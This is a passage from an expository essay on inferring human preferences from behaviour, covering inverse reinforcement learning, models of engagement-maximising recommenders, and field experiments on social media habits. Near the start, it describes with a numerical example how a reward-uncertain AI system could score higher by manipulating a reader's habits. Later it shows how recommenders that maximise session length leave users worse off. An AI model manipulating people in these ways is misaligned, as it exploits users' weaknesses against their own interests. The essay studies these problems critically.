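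The same framework can be used to define manipulation. If a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, the system may infer that they like it. But their reward function may be unchanged, and the advertisement may have exploited a weakness in their planner. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. This definition separates informative from manipulative advertising, but it is too broad, because a system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational would also count as overriding their preferences.

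Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a system that is uncertain about people's preferences can score higher by manipulating them. Suppose honest recommendations are worth 10 to a reader. A system could instead push the reader into habits that are worth 9 by the original reward function, but 200 by a new one that is very easy to satisfy. If the system assigns a 1% probability to the new function being correct, manipulating the reader has an expected value of 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200, or about 10.9. A system that maximises expected reward would therefore manipulate the reader, even though it assigns a 99% probability to this making them worse off.

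### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In practice, researchers assume a single planner, usually the softmax rule, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly how far a person can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward goes wrong, given unlimited data. They require the inferred reward either to imply the same best behaviour as the true one or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

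| Assumed planner | Recommends the same best behaviour | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Softmax | If the best action is always the most likely one | Only if nothing but α is wrong |

The softmax rule is therefore robust to almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as people still choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. Temptation violates this condition. Someone who would be better off abstaining but smokes at nine breaks out of ten takes the worse action most of the time.

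In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate prove that under both models, a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward function very wrong. They measure the disagreement between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the disagreement can reach 0.5, at which point the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

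A researcher who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong preferences, which can then lead to bad advice. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 98 units of pleasure today and 110 units of harm tomorrow, and the smoker's discount factor is 0.90. The harm counts as 99 today, so abstaining is better by 1. Using a softmax model with α = 1, a researcher can recover this gap from how often the person smokes. But a researcher who knows the size of the harm and assumes a discount factor of 0.92 thinks the harm counts as 101.2 today, and so has to infer a pleasure of 100.2 to match the behaviour. An adviser who uses this estimate with the smoker's true discount factor compares 100.2 with 99 and recommends smoking.

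The small error matters because the pleasure and the harm are both large and nearly cancel out. Many addictive goods have this structure, so this kind of inference works badly for them. Estimates of how people discount the future also vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the environment, such as misjudging how likely today's cigarette is to cause a craving tomorrow.

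These theorems allow for every possible reward function, so a researcher who could rule out enough of them might avoid the problem. The measure of disagreement also does not account for how much is at stake. With α = 1, someone who gains 0.01 from smoking smokes 50.25% of the time, while someone who loses 0.01 smokes 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the observed behaviour could reverse the inferred ranking, but confusing these two people would do very little harm.

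### How fast the errors grow

In the example above, the inferred pleasure of 100.2 is only 2.2 units too high. That error is modest by the numerical measure that Hong and colleagues use, but it reverses the advice. Their more hopeful conclusion also depends on the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, and that assumption excludes much of the ambiguity in Skalse and Abate's results.

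Hong and colleagues' smoothness condition requires, roughly, that if increasing a reward makes an option less popular, increasing it further doesn't make the option popular again. They show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. When the condition does hold, the guarantee can still be weak. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.92, their limit on the mismatch in behaviour is 10, which allows a model that gives the person's usual action a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

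The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer reward of 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of slipping. Hong and colleagues gradually made the person more short-sighted, or more confident of not slipping, while the inference method kept assuming noisy rationality. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose gradually as the person's behaviour moved further from the behaviour the method assumed.

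They also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's location from the imitator's behaviour. They started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and mixed in more and more of the imitator. The estimate improved steadily as the model became more accurate.

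This is good evidence that better models of people can improve inference. But each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. With a smoker there are at least two unknowns, the pleasure of smoking and the harm, and much of the difficulty is telling them apart.

### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) find in *Human irrationality* that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's, if the researcher models the bias correctly.

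An observer can infer how strongly a person prefers one option from how often they mistakenly choose the other. If a perfectly rational person always picks tea over coffee, the observer learns that tea is better for them, but not by how much. A softmax chooser with α = 1 picks tea 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

Systematic biases can also reveal what a person values. In one of Chan and colleagues' grid worlds, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. A short-sighted person takes the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer its value only from the short-sighted person's route. For a similar reason, Alice's lapse at the donut shop narrowed down how much she valued the cafe.

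Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. With 30 observed steps per trajectory, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than full rationality did. They then simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible sets of preferences:

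| How far ahead the driver plans | Typical probability given to the true preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

(The percentages are converted from the reported log losses.) Random guessing would also give 25%, so the behaviour of the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about its preferences. That driver always merged in much the same way, while the short-sighted drivers sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

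The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as softmax-rational, they sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. Getting the type of bias right but its strength wrong was often much better than assuming softmax. A researcher who knows that smokers are present-biased might therefore learn a lot from their lapses without knowing β exactly, but would need evidence other than the lapses to establish that bias.

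A similar contrast appears among the film viewers that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, who are still learning what they like. If a viewer ends up watching only thrillers, no method can guarantee finding out whether they like thrillers slightly more than comedies or vastly more. A system can recover the strength of the preference if the viewer keeps making softmax mistakes while their estimates of the films become accurate. It counts how often the viewer picks each film and converts the frequencies into rewards, and the viewer's early experiments matter less as the record grows.

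In both cases the viewer's tastes are fixed and only their knowledge changes. A teenager whose first hundred cigarettes create a craving produces much the same record as one who gradually discovers that he likes smoking, so the counting method would treat both as discovery.

### Learning the biases themselves

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming a bias. They trained a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network imitates a person's planning, a computer can search for the reward function that makes the network reproduce what the person did on a new map.

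Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that inferring both a person's rewards and how they plan from behaviour requires extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out a person who plans perfectly to minimise their reward, so Shah and colleagues also assume either that the researcher knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first train a neural network to plan using simulated optimal behaviour, then adjust it to fit the person's behaviour.

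They tested both versions on 12 simulated people. These were an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and over- and underconfident ones, each with and without softmax noise. Each run used 8,000 demonstrations on random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward:

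| Method | Average of all 12 | Noisy naive discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Assume softmax behaviour | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5 | 98.5 |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 75.8 |
| Learn the planner, with neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without either assumption, the method learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal planner's moves, while no other version predicted more than 64%. Steinhardt and Evans warn about this combination of good predictions and wrong values.

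Shah and colleagues are unenthusiastic about the successful versions because a neural network plans imperfectly. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favourable to learning. Across all 12 demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well behind both learned planners, and it scored below 10% on two of the noisy demonstrators.

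Better networks should reduce the planning errors, but they won't remove the need for the assumptions. It is reasonable to assume that someone crossing a grid acts near-optimally, but whether a smoker does is the question in dispute. Known rewards helped most with the noisy naive discounter, the closest of the 12 to someone giving in to temptation, but researchers can't get a set of smokers whose true rewards are already known.

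### Adjusting the rationality parameter

A more modest approach keeps the softmax rule and fits only α. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues fit α separately for three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two options, and decisions about when to stop a robot. People may be much more reliable at comparing two routes than at steering along one. In a calibration phase, Ghosal and colleagues give the person four known reward functions to pursue, collect five pieces of feedback for each, and choose the α that fits best.

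In simulations with softmax-rational people, the fitted α did nearly as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. If abstaining is truly better by 2.2, an α of 1 gives a single cigarette a probability of about 10%, so smoking one counts only moderately against the true preference. An α of 3 lowers that probability to about 0.1%, so one lapse can outweigh a lot of other evidence. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong α is harmless, because their theorem assumes unlimited data, while Ghosal and colleagues infer rewards from five pieces of feedback.

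Fitting α also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared only about the most intense moments of an experience, even though no value of α describes them exactly. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. In a study where seven people gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, fitting α improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which type of feedback to request.

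For the smoker who wants to quit, however, fitting α helps very little. If calibration showed that abstaining was better by 2.2, but the person smoked at nine breaks out of ten, the best non-negative α would be zero. The model would then treat every choice as a coin toss and learn nothing from it. An α of −1 would match the nine-in-ten rate, but it describes a noisy version of the perfect minimiser.

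Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary the parameter for each individual judgement. Their setting is the training of language models from human feedback, where people choose the better of two answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then:

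α = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the threshold at which the system starts to discount a choice, and k sets how sharply α falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, α is 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9. The estimate applies to the answer the person chose, not to the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps their full influence.

Horter and colleagues used one set of 205 questions covering eight biases and another of 30,000 covering 30. One such bias is judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They made the training data favour the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted parameter preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

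For the larger set, Horter and colleagues checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts on biases where it was systematically wrong. They could do this because the questions have correct answers. If a viewer chooses another angry video over going to bed, there is no known correct answer about whether this was a mistake, so the judge's verdict would itself be a normative assumption.

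## When a platform reads long sessions as satisfaction

A video platform mostly has records of what people watched and for how long. These records don't show whether a viewer's decision to watch another clip was a mistake, and long sessions look like a sign of enjoyment. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes modern recommender systems as trained to predict clicks, views and engagement, and argues that these signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

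*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a hypothetical platform whose owners want only to make users happy, leaving out the pursuit of advertising revenue that critics often blame for harm to users. The owners can still make users worse off, because they can't observe happiness and judge it by session length instead. The paper compares them to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

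### Value, span and moreishness

As in Peysakhovich's model, the user has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, but here system 2 can't override system 1, even with effort. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, they move on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and correctly allows for the time that system 1 will waste. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, a disputed choice.

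Three numbers describe the content:

- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user continues regardless.

The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.

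While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v − W on balance. This interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then gets nothing more from the feed, but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This overrun lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the wanted items and the overrun gives:

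Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app. If p is zero and only the span varies, longer sessions do mean happier users, so the platform's assumption is reasonable for some content.

### Longer sessions, unhappier users

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the outside option is worth 1. With a span of 0.9, the user wants ten items on average.

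| Span | Moreishness | Average session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the platform makes its feed steadily more moreish and tests each change on a random sample of users, sessions get longer in every test until moreishness reaches 10/11, and then people abruptly stop using the app. At 0.95, a session would last 29 items and leave them worse off by 9 units of utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility. They call the sudden exit going "cold turkey". Becker and Murphy's addicts also quit this way, but they take a large short-term loss, whereas these users lose nothing by leaving.

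Moreish content can also be good for users, because a funny video may appeal to both systems. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and the span stays at 0.9. Utility is then highest at a moreishness of about 0.68, where sessions last 12.2 items and have a utility of 14.7. A platform that maximises session length would raise moreishness to about 0.95, where sessions last 29.5 items and have a utility of zero.

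Session length can also mislead when system 1 plays no part. If a long series of instructional videos has a value of 1.2 per video and a span of 0.95, people watch 20 and gain 4. If a more concise series has a value of 4 per video and a span of 0.8, they watch only five but gain 15.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best available for users, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a higher span and a lower value. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length is close to the best policy. They compare such content to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

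### What session lengths leave out

In the table above, two feeds have an average session length of 20, but one gives users a utility of 0 and the other gives them 20. A platform that compares averages can't tell them apart. If it knew the model was correct, it could also look at how session lengths vary, since about 5% of sessions would end after a single item on the feed with no moreishness, compared with about 1% on the other.

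Even this doesn't work in general. A session's length is the sum of two random waiting times, one determined by the span and the other by the moreishness, so swapping the two numbers doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. If each item has a value of 3, a feed with span 0.9 and moreishness 0.8 gives a utility of 16, while a feed with span 0.8 and moreishness 0.9 gives a utility of 1. Session lengths have the same distribution on both feeds, with an average of 14 items. Even with unlimited data on session lengths, a platform therefore couldn't tell which feed people were happier with. The value of an item is even harder to infer, because once it is high enough for people to open the app, it doesn't affect how long they stay.

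Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity comes from not knowing how a person turns preferences into actions. Here the platform can have the right theory of how people make mistakes and still not know what those people want. But this problem is easier to fix, because a modest amount of other data can help.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking some users how satisfied they were after a session, and checking how their answers vary with its length. For the two feeds that session lengths can't distinguish, the model predicts these average utilities:

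| Items in the session | Span 0.9, moreishness 0.8 | Span 0.8, moreishness 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 38.7 | −5.7 |

A long session usually means that system 2 stayed interested on the first feed, but that the user got stuck on the second. Surveys produce far less data than viewing records, but the platform could use surveys to find out where the records are trustworthy. This works only if the answers reflect system 2's utility, an assumption about people that the viewing data can't confirm.

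The platform could also ask people how long they want to spend. If they want to watch 10 items but watch 19, the overrun is 9, which implies a moreishness of 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the overrun, because someone who never opens the app has none. In the funny-video example, the best feed has an overrun of about two items.

Another clue is how many people use the platform. Suppose that users' outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, while the value is still 2 and the span 0.9. Raising moreishness from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the average session from 11 items to 19, but the share of people who open the app falls from 88% to 37%, and total viewing falls by more than a quarter. A platform that measured only the sessions of its remaining users would count this as an improvement. (Some recommenders use return visits for a similar reason.)

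### Autoplay and enforced breaks

Autoplay raises moreishness by making it less likely that system 2 gets a chance to stop. The size of the effect depends on the content. If autoplay increased viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, Kleinberg and colleagues would take this as a sign that the gossip was more moreish.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix users in the US to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days, and compared their viewing with the previous six months. Relative to the control group, turning it off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes. These are large effects, since participants had previously averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session.

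The experiment supports the prediction that autoplay lengthens sessions, but it doesn't show that people regretted the extra viewing. Autoplay is also convenient, and participants disagreed about whether its effects outweighed its benefits. If people found shorter sessions much more satisfying, they might come back more often. The study found no clear effect on the time between sessions, although two weeks with 38 people in each group is a weak test.

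Breaks should have the opposite effect to autoplay. Kleinberg and colleagues model a break as an item with low value and low moreishness but a high span, because it doesn't satisfy anyone's appetite for videos. They also show that a random mixture of items behaves like a single kind of content with the average parameters. To see what this implies, suppose that one item in ten is a break, which has no value, leaves system 2's interest intact and takes as long as a video. The videos again have a value of 2 and a span of 0.9:

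| Moreishness of the videos | Type of break | Session length, including breaks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Always lets system 2 decide | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | Users swipe past 80% of the time | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | None | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | Always lets system 2 decide | 11.2 | 8.8 |

Effective breaks help users of the moreish feed considerably, but breaks that people swipe past without thinking do slightly more harm than good. On the less moreish feed, even an effective break is a small nuisance to users, though a shorter one would bother them less.

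Regulators have begun to consider such measures. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*, the Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen-time breaks. It considered TikTok's existing tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The model supports the Commission's emphasis on effectiveness, but data is needed to determine whether TikTok's videos are moreish enough for breaks to help.

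Breaks can help show whether long sessions reflect satisfaction. If many people leave immediately after a break, the content is probably moreish. If more and more people choose to add break reminders while a platform optimises for engagement, the optimisation is probably making them worse off.

Some sites let people choose the next video from a list instead. A longer list gives system 2 better options, but something on it is also more likely to catch system 1's attention first. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of doing so, a list of ten has a 65% chance. A platform that maximises engagement therefore tends to offer too many options. However, Kleinberg and colleagues also find a case where users of a longer list become choosier, watch less and are better off. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which distinguishes how enriching an item is from how tempting it is, similarly warns that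 an extra recommendation can stop users from choosing a better item.

### Where the model is too simple

Moreishness is only part of addiction. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that formal models of addictive substances, such as Becker and Murphy's, also describe how past consumption changes later utility. In their model, a three-hour session tonight has no effect on the value, span or moreishness of tomorrow's feed. The model covers the loss of self-control within a session, but it can't represent a growing habit or withdrawal. Someone who quit would return as soon as the feed was worth opening again, with no craving to bring them back earlier.

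The model also assumes that users correctly estimate how much a visit will be worth. Before the Netflix experiment, 95% of participants agreed that they felt in control of how long they spent watching, yet turning off autoplay shortened sessions by almost a third. The participants may have been happy with the longer sessions, but they may also have underestimated autoplay's effect on them. If someone thinks a feed's moreishness is 0.5 when it is really 0.95, then with a value of 2 and a span of 0.9, they expect to gain 9 from each visit but instead lose 9. Until they learn from this, they keep coming back for sessions of 29 items, and the platform never gets the warning that a sudden exit would have given.

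A third assumption, that system 2 loses interest all at once, matters less. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which each item is worth a fixed proportion less than the one before. Suppose the first item is worth 3 and the value falls by 10% each time. With no moreishness, the user watches 11 items. With a moreishness of 0.9, they try to leave after five because they know they may get stuck, but they still watch 14 on average. Above about 0.95, they stay away. As moreishness rises, session length now drops a little whenever users decide to try to leave one item sooner, but greater moreishness can still lengthen sessions while making users worse off.

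A more serious problem is that the model draws each item independently from the same pool, so the feed doesn't respond to what the user does. In November 2026, the European Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which describes a feed that recommends more of whatever type of content a user interacts with. If users interact most with moreish content, such a feed becomes more moreish as they scroll. The order of videos may matter too. In a case study on an experimental video platform, *WatchLens* (2026) varied only the recommendations beside each video, keeping the home feed policy, video pool and interface the same. Recommending similar videos led to longer sessions. This isn't a clean test of the independence assumption, because the recommendations may also have changed which videos people watched.

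### Steering the recommender

Users can also somewhat influence a feed that responds to them. Someone who wants fewer distracting videos can refuse to watch them and hope the recommender adjusts. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a person has to plan for this to be worthwhile.

One of Shirali's examples is a person who listens to music while working. Calm music suits the work, while songs by a favourite singer are distracting but keep the person listening longer. System 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the person listens. Suppose accepting calm music is worth 10 to the listener and accepting the singer's songs is worth 9, but the singer's songs keep them listening twice as long. The recommender maximises total listening time.

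Shirali models this as a Stackelberg game, in which some players commit to a strategy and another responds. The users commit to how often they will accept each kind of music. The recommender has enough data to predict how each type of user behaves, but it has to infer the current user's type from what they accept and refuse during the session.

Our listener must accept the singer less than half the time to make calm music the better choice for the recommender. If enough users share the listener's preference, the recommender plays calm music from the start. But if most people open the app to hear the singer, the recommender starts with the singer, and our listener has to refuse to show that their preference is different.

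Refusing gives up 9 now in exchange for 1 extra on every later recommendation. If the listener discounts by a factor of γ per recommendation, the later gains are worth γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 9 only if γ is above 0.9. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ):

Horizon needed = value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer) = 10 ÷ (10 − 9) = 10 recommendations

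A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, for a total of 900 over 100 recommendations. Refusing once at the start would have led to a total of 990.

Suppose the platform adds a button that signals disinterest, and pressing it takes the listener 0.5 in effort. The click immediately reveals the listener's type, so they no longer have to refuse the singer completely to show it. They can accept the singer just under half the time, which is worth about 4.5, or 4 after subtracting the effort of the click. Steering now means giving up 5 instead of 9, and the horizon needed falls from 10 recommendations to 6.

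The listener still has to refuse the singer about half the time because the recommender only maximises listening. Even with an exact model of the listener, it would keep playing the singer if that model predicted that the listener would always accept. This makes the button less useful for very tempting content. If the singer held the listener's attention ten times as long as calm music, the listener would have to refuse nine times out of ten, and the horizon would fall only to 9.6. A recommender that treated the click as an instruction, not just as evidence of future listening, would avoid this problem.

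A long horizon doesn't necessarily mean that users suffer much harm. If the singer were worth only 5, a horizon of 2 would be enough, but a listener who failed to steer would lose half the possible benefit instead of a tenth. If the singer were worth less than nothing, the listener would refuse without having to plan ahead, because system 2 fully controls what they accept. Shirali's model therefore describes how passable content crowds out better content. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, unlike Shirali's, describes people who keep scrolling when they would rather stop.

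Shirali also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the recommender already knows everyone's strategy. A real recommender has to learn these strategies, so a single refusal may not be enough. The assumption that people try to steer recommendations at all is more plausible, since Shirali cites laboratory and online experiments in which users changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations. The model leaves out content creators, who may produce more of whatever holds attention.

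Session length also matters. In the model, what a user wants is fixed within a session but can change between sessions. The person who wants calm music at work may want the singer in the evening, so they may have to signal again each time. If a session contains only five recommendations, even the click isn't worth it, because the user gives up 5 at the start to gain only 1 on each of the remaining four.

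## A field experiment on social media addiction

Someone who is logged as spending two and a half hours a day on social media may love it or wish they could stop. Offering a time limit that starts tomorrow should help to distinguish these cases, because only someone who wishes they could stop has much reason to accept it. In a 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues made such an offer and also paid some people to use their phones less. They therefore estimated what people want from choices the experiment was designed to produce, as well as from records of use.

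### Payments and time limits

Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app written for the study that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The final sample was 1,933 people, who answered four surveys at three-week intervals and kept the app for another six weeks.

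The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. (Allcott and colleagues call the total social media use, although people also use browsers for many other things.)

A random quarter of participants could earn a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Independently of this, a random 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could then extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all.

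### A habit that outlasted the payments

During the three weeks of payments, the bonus group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. Its use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as habit formation predicts. The difference was 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that. If people had no habits, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

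The experiment doesn't show what the habit consists of. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may respond automatically to cues, and also that online friendships may fade when people neglect them. The difference matters for well-being, because someone whose friendships have faded may have lost something they value.

Allcott and colleagues announced the bonus early, which let them run a version of the test that economists had applied to announced cigarette taxes. Someone who plans ahead should cut down before the payments start. Use fell by 5 minutes a day during the waiting period, but mostly in the first half, when planning ahead should have had less effect. In the second half it fell by only 2 minutes a day, while the economists' model predicts a fall of 16 minutes for someone who takes full account of habits.

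Participants nevertheless understood their habits well. On average, they predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and correctly expected part of the effect to last. But they didn't act on this knowledge in advance. A researcher who had only the usage records might have concluded that participants didn't know social media was habit-forming.

### Limits set the day before

Of the people who could set limits, 89% at some point set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is evidence of a self-control problem, because a person with consistent preferences wouldn't need a limit.

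Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% more than $10. When choosing between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they wanted to give themselves an incentive to use their phones less, even if it meant earning less.

However, participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just shown them their recent app use and offered a reward for an accurate prediction. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people foresaw about three quarters of the temptation they would face, which makes the average participant closer to sophisticated than to naive, in the terms used for smokers.

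The limits people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had never extended them, but the actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because they did. An extension could be a lapse, but it could also be a sensible response to something new, such as a message from a friend who needs help. The random delays could help distinguish these cases. If temptation fades within minutes, someone who has to wait five minutes before using Instagram again makes a calmer decision, much as Peysakhovich's dieter does when ordering a snack for later. Allcott and colleagues are analysing the delays in a separate study with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

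People with limits spent about half of the time they saved, 12 minutes a day, on other apps on the same phone. The bonus produced no such shift. Some people with limits may have moved to another distraction, or to apps they were happier to use.

### From 22 minutes to 31%

To estimate how much use results from self-control problems in the long run, Allcott and colleagues built a model that combines temptation with habit. In its simplest version, a person's daily hours of use are:

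Use = (ξ + γ + ζs − p) ÷ |η|

Here ξ is how appealing the first hour is when the person judges it in advance, and γ is the extra pull of temptation at the moment of choice. The habit stock s records past use, and ζ is how much each unit of it adds to the appeal. The price p is normally zero, but it is $2.50 an hour under the bonus because participants give up that money by using the apps. |η| is how quickly the appeal of another hour falls as use rises. This version assumes that people ignore the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit, which is close to what participants did while waiting for the bonus.

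Taste and temptation enter this equation only as the sum ξ + γ, so a researcher could observe someone's use for years, at many different prices, and still not know how much of it they would have chosen in advance. The limits provide the missing information if they remove γ and change nothing else.

The price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, or about 22 minutes per dollar. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes. Temptation therefore has the same effect on use as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour.

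Habit amplifies this effect. The way the bonus wore off implies that if someone keeps their use one minute a day lower, their weaker habit eventually lowers it by a further 0.49 minutes. That weakens the habit again and lowers use by another 0.24 minutes, and so on, for a total of almost 2 minutes. Removing temptation permanently would therefore reduce use by about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the original 153 minutes, instead of 24.3.

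This figure depends heavily on how quickly the habit fades, which the experiment measured imprecisely. The reduction of 12 minutes in the final three weeks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18. With the other results unchanged, a reduction of 8 minutes would have implied a long-run effect of temptation of 39 minutes a day, and a reduction of 16 minutes would have implied 74.

The model also assumes that the limits removed all temptation. Allcott and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because if the limits removed only part of the temptation, its full effect must be larger. But the model could also overestimate temptation if some participants set tight limits because the survey had encouraged them to. Other methods of estimating temptation gave values between about $1 and $3 an hour.

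A bigger problem is that habits may not respond to limits in the way they respond to payments. According to the model, the limits should have become more effective as people's habits weakened. With the estimated parameters, the reduction should have grown from 24 minutes a day to about 41 by the last three weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, and was 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits or that habits may work differently with self-control tools. If habits don't amplify the effect of limits at all, the estimate falls from 31% of use to about 16%, which is the reduction the experiment measured directly. The 31% estimate is an extrapolation that the later weeks of the experiment don't support very well.

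### Does a commitment reveal a preference?

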